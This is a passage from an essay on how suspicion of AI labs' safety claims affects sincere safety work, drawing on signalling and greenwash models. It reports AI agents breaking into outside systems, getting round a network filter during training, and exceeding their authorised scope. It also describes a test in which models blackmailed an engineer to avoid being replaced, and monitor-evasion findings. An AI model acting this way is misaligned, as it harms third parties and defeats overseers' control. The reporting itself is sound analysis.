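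The board dismissed Altman on 17 November for not being "consistently candid" with it. He was back within a week, and Toner left the board. The paper was only one of several grievances, and a law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the episode shows that publicly crediting a competitor's restraint may damage a director's position.

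### What some real sacrifices cost

Daniel Kokotajlo left his AI governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, which he estimated was roughly 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity.

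Kokotajlo therefore seems to have lost nothing in the end, but a signal's credibility depends on what the sender expects to lose when he decides. His refusal left him free to build a career as a critic and forecaster, but few people would give up most of their savings for a better chance of a job at a non-profit. Despite his sacrifice, critics named him two years later among the supposed organisers of Coxon's resignation.

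The labs' own sacrifices in 2026 mostly followed accidents. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused some of the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

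Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

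None of these companies has published what its decision cost. The estimates for OpenAI below are based on the assumption that each new model adds 10% to sales, and any error in that assumption changes them proportionally. They use yearly revenue of $40 billion for August, as The Business Times reported, and $70 billion for late September, which Axios attributed to unnamed sources.

| Act | Rough cost | Who paid | Self-interested explanation |
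|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refuses to sign | $1.7 million expected, apparently nothing in the end | He and his family | Freedom to build a career as a critic |
| OpenAI's August pause | $150 million | Shareholders, including staff with equity | A second break-in could bring lawsuits and new laws |
| Anthropic's August pause | Probably less, since it paused only its riskier training | Shareholders, including staff with equity | It was about to sell shares to the public |
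| OpenAI's September pause | $135 million a week, with no end date | Shareholders, and customers who had to wait | Agents that escape controls are a legal danger to their owner |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | $580 million a month, partly the same loss as the pause | Shareholders, and customers who had to wait | Businesses won't pay for a model that exceeds its instructions |

The sums look large, but they are weak evidence of motive. Even a company indifferent to strangers would stop after its agents broke into somebody else's computers, because continuing could cost it more than stopping. In Spence's terms, the pause was no longer much more expensive for an insincere lab than for a sincere one. A pause before any accident or investigation would be much better evidence.

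The pauses are also poor evidence of a publicity campaign. OpenAI's decision to shelve its model became known through a newspaper report, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days earlier, so disappointed customers had an alternative. At least one leading sceptic had asked for such pauses. "If you can't control it, then don't do it", David Sacks told CBS News in mid-September, as Asianet Newsable reports. By that standard, he should give OpenAI some credit for stopping less than two weeks later, whatever its reasons.

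People also judge a company's sacrifice by what else the company does. Amodei defended Anthropic with his list of expensive decisions, which also included a 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund, in reply to a list by Nathan Calvin of Encode. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up Anthropic's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses both lists, notes that Amodei himself said one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his own list. Amodei is right, so one more item would be unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts him.

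### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

An outside evaluator can help with this problem. In the example of the two labs, the sincere lab won't delay if the public gives it only half credit for doing so. If an evaluator's confirmation that the lab ran the tests raises the credit to 70 per cent, the delay earns 4.9, which is more than its cost of 4. Nobody has to decide whether the lab's leaders are good people. But the evaluator helps only if the public trusts it more than it trusts the lab.

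METR, the non-profit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano ran. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team and took it independent in 2023, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Several of her staff also came from the labs. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names Josh Engels, formerly of DeepMind, and Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic.

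Sacks, quoted in a Townhall column by Erick Erickson, says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". According to a disclosure at the end of the column, Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, not Dustin Moskovitz, as the column says.

Kevin Bass makes the fullest version of the accusation in a post on X that had nearly five million views within days (Bass, 2026). He argues that Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, where their value has grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion. The foundation's money, he says, supports the evaluator METR, as well as groups that warn the public about AI, such as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, so METR can't risk saying anything that would hurt Anthropic. He concludes that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll".

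Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify his claims but gives some facts that bear on them:

- **The shares.** *Forbes* put the donated stake at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz confirmed that his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and said he gets "no personal benefit". Good Ventures' latest tax filing does not list Anthropic by name.
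- **The journalists.** Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that works closely with Good Ventures, has given Tarbell $3.7 million. Tarbell says that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but that donors don't control its reporting.
- **The family tie.** Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

Bass's second step is weakest when applied to METR. METR publishes a long list of supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Pew and Britain's AI Security Institute, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient is on it. Its first large grant, worth about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). But the list also includes recommendations by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund,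 so METR has a funding tie to an Anthropic investor. METR does not give the amount in the list, and it also thanks "many others" without naming them.

The word "payroll" is wrong if METR's account is accurate. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and in *Why donate?* it also rules out gifts from employees of the leading labs. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes said METR was open to donations from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR still uses a lot of free access to the labs' models, which it would otherwise have to buy.

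Barnes had a personal conflict of interest too, because she held OpenAI equity from her time there. She writes that the company would not let her donate it, so in 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80 per cent. This was a costly signal from an evaluator, though few of METR's accusers seem to have heard of it.

Even if Bass were right about the money, the incentive would be modest. Suppose donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic supplied 30 per cent of METR's funding, a damning report cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, and those donors reduced their grants in proportion. METR would lose 6 per cent of its funding, or around $4 million of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR's *Updates* records over six months. It would presumably lose far more if it were caught hiding a serious danger.

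METR depends more heavily on access. Its agreement with Anthropic was for eight weeks, according to Protos, and Anthropic can decline to renew it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Friendship with former colleagues could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

METR has published findings that an evaluator that existed to flatter Anthropic would be unlikely to publish. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four companies, including Anthropic, plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small operations outside their owners' control.

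A November report from METR is harder to interpret. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of a year earlier, while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the finding came out in the month when Anthropic planned to sell its shares. The finding was embarrassing for a company that calls for restraint, but it might have pleased investors, so it is weak evidence of whether METR is independent.

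Anthropic also redacted a good deal of that report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster. That may be so, but a reader who distrusts both organisations then cannot verify the central estimate.

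### What would satisfy both sides

Sacks and Bass suspect METR of helping to exaggerate AI's dangers so that Congress will pass rules, while many safety advocates worry that an evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill will understate those dangers. METR itself has discouraged people from expecting too much of it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described its early work with the labs as pilots of "informal" procedures.

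The easiest improvement would be for METR to publish the amounts of its donations. Epoch AI, another non-profit that studies AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date in *Funders*, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Readers can see how much Epoch depends on that donor. If METR did the same, people could replace Bass's guesses with a percentage.

Donors could also remove the link between an AI company's share price and their grants. Coefficient Giving says it will immediately give the Against Malaria Foundation any equity from its own charitable investments in AI companies. A similar rule for the Anthropic shares in Moskovitz's foundation would address most of Bass's complaint.

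It would not answer the complaint that labs choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic decides who meets that standard. Its other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that partners commercially with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. That is a more direct financial tie than any Bass has shown for METR.

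Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Those examiners work for the government, so a bank can't replace one who annoys it.

Government examiners might not satisfy everyone, since many safety advocates distrust the present administration as much as Sacks distrusts METR. A lab could instead let each camp nominate an evaluator. Both evaluators would get the same data, agree on the questions beforehand and publish their answers side by side. If Sacks's nominee and METR reached the same conclusion about a model, neither camp could easily dismiss it. The lab would have to show its secrets to more people, and CSET is right that such openness has to be weighed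 against security.

### Why cynicism is slow to correct itself

Better evidence helps only if it changes people's beliefs, and psychologists have found a reason distrust tends to persist. In 2010 Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested how well people judge whether strangers will repay their trust. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, the researchers gave each of 120 participants €7.50 to keep or hand to a stranger. If the participant handed it over, the stranger received €30 and could return €15 or keep everything.

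Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whom to trust. According to the abstract from the Association for Psychological Science, they underestimated how many were trustworthy, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Some participants then learned what a stranger had done only if they had trusted that person, while others learned it every time. Those who always learned it became less cynical than both the first group and people who got no feedback.

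The explanation is that someone who trusts a cheat soon finds out, while someone who refuses to trust an honest person usually never learns what would have happened. Fetchenhauer, in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, also considers the possibility that people lean towards distrust because they find betrayal worse than a missed opportunity. That can be a sensible policy, but it doesn't make their estimate of other people's trustworthiness accurate.

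The problem could be worse for AI labs than in the experiment, because a lab can respond to disbelief by no longer making sacrifices, as in Spence's model. The strangers in the videos had already made their choices, so a participant's cynicism could not change how they behaved. But the problem could also be milder, because the public often learns what a lab did whether or not people trust the lab. Anyone could see, for example, that xAI eventually published its model card.

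Cynicism may also last because it looks clever. *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2019) found in four studies that people tend to expect cynics to be more intelligent. In three further studies, using data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic skill. Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical* adds that cynics are worse at spotting liars, though 85 per cent of people would choose a cynic to do it.

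These are averages, and they don't show that cynicism makes anyone less able. Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that lower ability could instead lead to cynicism, because people who find it hard to detect a trick protect themselves by trusting nobody. They also found that more able people were cynical where their society gave them good reason to be. Someone who distrusts AI labs after reading about their abandoned promises to pause may be making the same kind of judgement.

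Neither pair of researchers studied AI companies. A student deciding whether to return €15 is not under pressure from investors, and a general belief that people are selfish is different from doubts about one industry. Still, the experiment suggests that looking up the outcome in every case, including those where one expected the worst, could help and would be easy to try.

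## Do false accusations discourage sincere work and openness?

A lab may stop making sacrifices if nobody believes they are sincere, as in Spence's signalling model. Suspicion could also affect people who can't offer a sacrifice as large as a delay. Honest advisers might keep quiet, organisations might publish less, and people who care about safety might avoid the work or leave it. Nobody has measured any of these effects in AI, so the argument that they occur depends on theory, research on other industries and a few individual accounts.

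| Possible cost | Theory | Evidence from other fields | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advisers stay silent | Strong, under particular conditions | Hard to collect, because silence leaves no record | A few people's accounts |
| Organisations disclose less | Strong for some organisations, and the reverse for others | Moderate that it happens, weak on why | No clear case |
| People avoid or leave safety work | Weak | An argument about tech ethics, without figures | A few individual decisions, with other explanations |

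### An honest adviser who sounds like a lobbyist

Someone who wants to give good advice can have a reason to give bad advice if good advice would make people distrust her. *Political Correctness*, by the economist Stephen Morris (2001), models this problem mathematically. Its example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, people may take her for a racist and ignore her on everything else. The model applies equally well to an AI researcher whose honest opinion happens to suit her employer.

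Suppose Leila works at a lab, and a senator asks her whether a law requiring 60 days of testing before each release would prevent disasters. She concludes from her research that it would, and such conclusions are right 80 per cent of the time. Her employer wants the law because it expects the tests to be harder for its competitors. Leila cares only that the senator makes good decisions, this year and next.

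The senator starts out thinking that the law has a 50 per cent chance of working, and that there is a 50 per cent chance Leila is a mouthpiece who would support it whatever the evidence. If she supports the law, his confidence that it would work rises only to 60 per cent, whereas it would rise to 80 per cent if he were sure she was honest. If she opposes the law, his confidence falls to 20 per cent, because a mouthpiece would never oppose it.

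Her answer also affects what he thinks of her.

| Leila's advice | What happens later | Senator's confidence that she is honest, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the law | It works | 44% |
| Supports the law | It fails | 17% |
| Opposes the law | Either | 100% |

Leila loses credibility by supporting the law, even if she turns out to be right, because a mouthpiece would have given the same advice. Morris proves that giving the answer expected of a mouthpiece never improves an adviser's reputation, as long as the listener learns something from the advice.

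Next year the senator will face a much more important decision, such as whether to let labs build systems that improve themselves. If he has stopped trusting Leila by then, he will discount advice that he badly needs. So even if she is neither vain nor ambitious, she may tell him to reject the testing law, which she thinks would save lives, so that he will believe her later.

Once the senator realizes that honest researchers are opposing the law to protect their names, he learns little about the law from their opposition. Mouthpieces will start to oppose it too, since supporting it makes them look bad and no longer persuades anyone. If next year's decision matters enough, he learns nothing from this year's advice.

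Morris points out that this complete breakdown is certain only when the current decision is fairly unimportant compared with later ones. His result also assumes that the adviser can offer only her opinion. If Leila could give the senator data he could check, she could prove her findings. If she valued telling the truth for its own sake, she would be more likely to support the law and accept the damage to her reputation.

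The model also assumes that everyone knows which way a biased adviser would lean. Lab researchers face suspicion in both directions, since David Sacks thinks they exaggerate the danger and many safety advocates think the labs play it down. If both suspicions are equally strong, advisers can still give honest yes-or-no advice, because neither answer looks safer for their reputation. But when advisers can choose from a range of answers, Morris expects them to cluster in the middle. A researcher who thought catastrophe very likely, or almost impossible, would say something moderate.

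Suspicion can even push experts towards the unpopular answer. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, built on Morris's model and found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take a politically incorrect position to protect their reputations. So it is safer to say that suspicion distorts advice than that it always silences people.

False accusations haven't silenced everyone in AI. Evan Hubinger publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic, although he must have known that people would call it marketing. Researchers could survey lab staff on whether they have ever withheld advice because it would make them look biased, but nobody seems to have done this.

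### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Suspicion does more harm when the people who hold it can go to court. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, and it suspected that Musk was behind some of the non-profits that opposed the plan. In October, NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony.

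Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home, during dinner with his wife. It demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI had asked his group for records of everyone it had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. Both said Musk did not fund their groups.

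Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask who funded Encode and whether it was working with Musk. That justifies asking about Encode's funding, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted Calvin's messages about a state law unrelated to the lawsuit.

Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover The Midas Project because of the subpoena, and that making a group uninsurable could restrict what it says as effectively as frightening it. Answering a subpoena also takes lawyers' time, which is a much heavier burden for a group with a handful of staff than for OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

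Neither group stopped criticising. A year later Calvin was attacking Anthropic's draft bill, and Johnston was publishing research on the accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. But we are most likely to hear from recipients like these, since a group that had decided to stay quiet would be unlikely to announce it. The episode is also better evidence about the effects of legal pressure than about those of accusation. If OpenAI had only said on X that Musk was paying its critics, the groups could have denied it without expense and kept their insurance.

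### Which companies stop publishing?

Environmental campaigners noticed long ago that companies claiming to be green attract more anger than those that don't. At the Earth Summit in Johannesburg in 2002, activists gave BP a mock award for greenwash because it advertised its renewable energy while drilling for oil. Exxon, which openly doubted climate change, attracted less attention. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) asked how a company should respond if activists punish half-truths more than silence.

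They define greenwash as publishing good results while withholding bad ones. In their model, a company has two projects, each of which succeeds or fails, and it might not know the results when it reports. It can omit results but can't lie about them. If it publishes one success and says nothing about the other project, an activist investigates. If she finds that the company was hiding a failure, she runs a campaign that costs it money.

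Suppose two labs each have two safety projects, and each success adds $10 million to the lab's value while a failure adds nothing. The respected lab's projects succeed 90 per cent of the time, but it tests little and knows each result half the time. The distrusted lab's projects succeed 30 per cent of the time, and it knows each result 90 per cent of the time. Each lab now knows that one of its projects succeeded and the other failed. The table shows what investors would think each lab's two projects were worth, in millions of dollars, with and without an expected penalty of $6 million for hiding the failure.

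| What the lab publishes | Respected lab, no penalty | Respected lab, penalty | Distrusted lab, no penalty | Distrusted lab, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the success | 18.2 | 13 | 10.4 | 7 |
| Nothing | 16.4 | 15.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without the penalty, both labs publish only the success. With it, the respected lab publishes nothing. Investors assume that its unreported projects probably went well, and they know it often has no results to report, so silence does it little harm. If the distrusted lab stayed silent, investors would assume it knew it had failed, so it has to publish its one success, and the penalty makes it publish the failure too.

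Lyon and Maxwell call the companies that go quiet "uninformed greens" and the ones that open up "informed browns". The line between them is at *r* = 1/(2 − θ), where *r* is the chance that a project succeeds and θ is the chance that the company knows the result. A company that knows half its results is on the green side if more than 67 per cent of its projects succeed. One that knows 90 per cent of its results needs a success rate above 91 per cent.

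Even accurate accusations can reduce disclosure in this model, where the activist never accuses an innocent company. False ones could reduce it further. Suppose the respected lab knows of one success and has no result yet for the other project. Publishing the success would make the projects worth $19 million, compared with $15.5 million if it said nothing. If it expected a false accusation to cost it more than $3.5 million, it would do better to say nothing.

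One remedy suggested by the model is to make companies measure more. As θ approaches 100 per cent, nobody believes that a company is silent out of ignorance, so full disclosure becomes its best choice. Required testing or on-site outside evaluators would have the same effect on an AI lab. Lyon and Maxwell also cite evidence suggesting that scrutiny often increases disclosure. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave environmental issues in their annual reports.

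xAI behaved somewhat like an informed brown when it began to publish model cards after rivals attacked it for having none, though new European rules were also pushing it that way. No lab is an equally good example of an uninformed green. A lab that had gone quiet for this reason would be hard to identify, because it would look like one that had nothing to report.

### How many companies hide their climate goals?

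Greenhushing is when companies hide their environmental goals or achievements. Most figures on it come from South Pole, a Swiss consultancy that also sells carbon credits. South Pole (2022) surveyed the heads of sustainability at more than 1,200 large companies with net-zero targets in 12 countries. The Japan Times (2022) reports that 23 per cent of those with science-based targets did not intend to publicise them, and that more than two-thirds of the companies called themselves heavy emitters.

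South Pole (2024) repeated the exercise with more than 1,400 companies and reported that in nine of 14 sectors, most companies were deliberately saying less about climate. Sources disagree on the overall share. The New Statesman reports that 58 per cent of all the companies planned to say less in public, but Green Lodging News applies that figure only to the 44 per cent that found communication harder than before, which would be about 26 per cent of the whole sample. The second reading is probably right, because the NewClimate Institute, a research group, also puts the share at about a quarter.

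The companies in South Pole's *Net Zero Report 2024* (2024) are not typical, because to qualify as "climate-conscious" each needed a director-level head of sustainability and, outside Singapore, more than 1,000 employees. NewClimate Institute says that nobody independently checked the companies' answers, that greenhushing has no agreed definition and that there is little evidence of a trend.

The surveys also don't show that fear of accusation is the main reason companies keep quiet. According to Ecotextile News, South Pole in 2022 named media scrutiny, criticism from campaigners and the threat of lawsuits only as possible reasons. In 2024 companies most often said they kept quiet because they expected stricter regulation. Some may also have expected to miss their targets and kept quiet to avoid a true accusation.

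Academic research better supports the link with accusation. In *Strategic Silence* (2017), Carlos and Lewis studied companies that earned an environmental certification but did not advertise it. They interpret this silence as a way to avoid looking hypocritical. On the LSE's blog, they argue that it harms everyone, because companies copy good practices from one another and can't copy those they don't hear about. They also warn that activists who monitor companies too aggressively could stifle the practices they want to encourage.

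Other companies play down their environmental progress to satisfy investors. In the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, Thomas Lyon, who helped to devise the greenwash model, says that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely". A company may hide environmental spending from investors who think it is a waste of money, even though no activist would object to it. An AI lab about to sell shares could play down its safety spending for the same reason, rather than because of critics of safety-washing.

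### A blackmail test, eighteen months later

The best-known AI disclosure that critics turned against the company behind it is a test Anthropic published in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers had the model act as an office assistant at an invented company. It read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers deliberately left the model only two options, to accept being replaced or to blackmail the engineer. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

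A month later Anthropic published similar experiments on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80 per cent. Other companies' models evidently had the same problem, though Anthropic was the company that had tested for it.

Wilcox (2026), a software engineer, cited the 84 per cent figure in a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media shortly after Anthropic's shares went on sale in November. He accurately called the test extreme and simulated, but he didn't mention that Anthropic ran it and published the result. He listed the result alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books, and concluded that a company with such a record "has no business lecturing America" on responsible AI.

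Earlier in the column, Wilcox mocks the company's "relentless, sci-fi warnings". By the end, he treats one of the most sci-fi examples, an AI that blackmails an engineer to avoid being replaced, as a plain fact about Anthropic's product. Anthropic had published the result as a reason to take such risks seriously, but Wilcox uses it to argue against listening to the company.

Wilcox can fairly hold the result against the model, since a model that attempts blackmail is worse than one that doesn't. But the figure isn't evidence that Anthropic is less fit to discuss safety than its competitors, whose models did much the same. Unfortunately, using it this way also teaches other labs that running such tests exposes them to criticism, because Wilcox would have had no percentage to quote if Anthropic had never run the test.

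There is no clear sign that any lab has acted on this lesson. Anthropic published the larger study after the first result had become notorious. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations, which was far more embarrassing than anything in a simulation. Two other episodes look more like retreats from openness. xAI deleted the AI Security Institute's findings about Grok 4 without giving a reason. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report, but said it did so to keep information from competitors.

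This is weak reassurance, because outsiders can see when a lab deletes a paragraph but not when a manager decides against a test whose result might end up in a newspaper. SB 53 also now requires large developers to publish some safety information, so a fall in voluntary disclosure might be hard to notice. Nobody has published a count of the unflattering results in each lab's system cards over several years, which could show whether the number fell after hostile coverage.

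### From ethics washing to ethics bashing

Accusations can also damage a whole field. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti agrees that ethics-washing was on the rise, but she criticises the "ethics bashing" that grew out of attacks on it. She thinks some critics came to treat moral philosophy as the same thing as companies' ethics boards and codes.

She attributes ethics bashing to three misunderstandings. Some people see philosophy only as a communications strategy for covering up bad behaviour. Others see it as competing for time with political organising and representation. Still others dismiss it as ivory-tower theorising about problems that need practical solutions.

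Bietti answers that moral philosophy is a way of asking questions, including whether a company should regulate itself at all. A critic who says a powerless ethics board is wrong because it lets a company judge its own case is already making an ethical argument. If critics stop making ethical arguments because companies have misused the word "ethics", they lose a good way of explaining what the companies did wrong.

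Critics can be very hard on corporate ethics without making this mistake. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, finds that both scientists and businesses have taken up ethics superficially, but he thinks the real dispute is over what ethics involves and who gets to define it, rather than whether people should be ethical. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), whose subtitle describes it as a genealogy of "philosophical sell-outs", is much closer to what Bietti describes. It calls the idea that "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics "naïve, and in fact ridiculous", and says they typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects. But it appears on a philosophy blog and dismisses the philosophers whom companies employ rather than philosophy itself.

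The same confusion could easily affect AI safety. A reader who learns that labs use alignment research for publicity may decide that "alignment" is only a publicity word. But the study by Ren and colleagues showing that some alignment benchmarks mostly measure general capability was itself safety research. People who dismissed the whole field would also dismiss one of the best tools for exposing safety-washing by labs.

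Bietti's argument is about ideas, and she doesn't count how many philosophers gave up on technology or how many students chose another subject. We can reasonably conclude from her work that accusations of washing can spread from a practice to a discipline, but not how often this happens or whether it has changed anyone's career.

### How lab researchers take the charge

A dispute on an online forum illustrates how safety researchers can react to the word "safety-washing". A critic suggested that it applied to some research from Anthropic's fellows programme, in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers. Lab researchers objected. One knew several of the people involved and was confident that they sincerely cared about safety, though he accepted that they could be wrong about what would help. He took the word as an attack on their motives and asked the critic to consider first the simpler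 explanation that they had made a mistake. Another defender judged that at least four of the programme's six papers were really aimed at safety.

A second critic replied that nobody had accused the researchers of scheming. He compared them to scientists studying "cigarette safety" at a tobacco company, who may believe in their work while their employer's interests bias their conclusions. He argued that if people treat a suggestion of bias as a personal attack, they will demand more proof for it than for other explanations and will miss real cases.

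He is right that people should be able to raise the possibility. But one side thought the word implied intent and the other didn't. A critic can make the same point without leaving anyone to wonder whether they are being called a liar, by writing that a paper will mainly make models more capable or that its conclusions suit the company suspiciously well.

The dispute shows that the charge offends people, but not that it drives them away. Only one participant mentioned a career decision. That person was still considering the programme, but suspected that all their ideas for short-term safety research would do more harm than good by making AI more capable. The accusation may have prompted this doubt about the research, but a sincere critic would want people to have such doubts before starting.

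Silence can also protect a lab from criticism. The second critic said he had spoken to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and shared his view but would not say so publicly, partly because of non-disclosure agreements that the company has said it doesn't plan to enforce. Readers can't verify this, but if it is true, some of the people who keep quiet would otherwise have made the accusation themselves.

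In an earlier case, a critic asked the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to reconsider advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because labs could use alignment work to look responsible. He complained that nine months later it had removed one of the jobs and changed little else. Accusations do not seem to have had much effect on 80,000 Hours as a route into the labs.

The pressure to leave may now be coming from people with more influence. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, advised people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. His advice is addressed to people who mean well, so it is not an accusation of safety-washing, but it could still change who works at the labs. Suppose that 60 of a lab's 100 safety staff would object to a dangerous release. If half of those 60 followed Bengio's advice, only 30 of the remaining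 70, or 43 per cent, would object. An accusation that the lab's safety staff never stand up to management would then be closer to the truth.

No one knows how many people have left or turned down jobs for such reasons. The estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at four labs covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the number is falling. Finding out would take yearly staff counts, as well as interviews with people who left or declined an offer, including those who did so for a better salary elsewhere.

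### What accusations prevent

Any harm that accusations do to sincere people must be weighed against the safety-washing they deter. In Morris's model, a mouthpiece who fears exposure will sometimes give honest advice, and the senator gradually learns whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice from sincere advisers, depending on the circumstances, so his model doesn't support a general argument against suspicion.

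In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a larger penalty always reduces greenwash, even when it also reduces disclosure, so the lost disclosure matters less than it first appears. When the respected lab goes quiet, the public no longer hears about its success, but the lab would otherwise have published a half-truth that hid a failure. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes real companies that look transparent because they report their relatively harmless effects on the environment, while hiding how they actually perform.

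Criticism has also improved some of what the labs do in public. For example, Anthropic promised within days of the backlash to revise its draft bill. Those critics mostly objected to particular clauses, so they risked very little harm to sincere people.

Accusations may also do some good by steering people away from certain jobs. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* describes a researcher hired for four years to advise a project on the responsible use of AI in government decisions. His team tells him that it will put his recommendations directly into practice, then argues them away or ignores them. He is sincere, and his presence helps the project look responsible. If an accusation of ethics-washing had put him off taking the job, he could have spent those four years on work that somebody used.

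Some people would still advise him to stay. Even a powerless safety researcher can see what a lab is doing, talk to its engineers and keep a written record of ignored warnings. He would also be there if the management changed. These are good reasons to stay if he uses his access, for example by reporting a serious danger to a regulator, but they are much weaker if he keeps waiting for a better moment to object.

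A safety researcher at a lab who is accused by an outsider of working only for show could ask when her team's advice last delayed a release or changed a product. If she can name an occasion, the accusation is probably wrong, and leaving because of it would be a loss. If she has been there for three years and can't, she may have learned something useful about her job from the accusation, even if the accuser was wrong about her.
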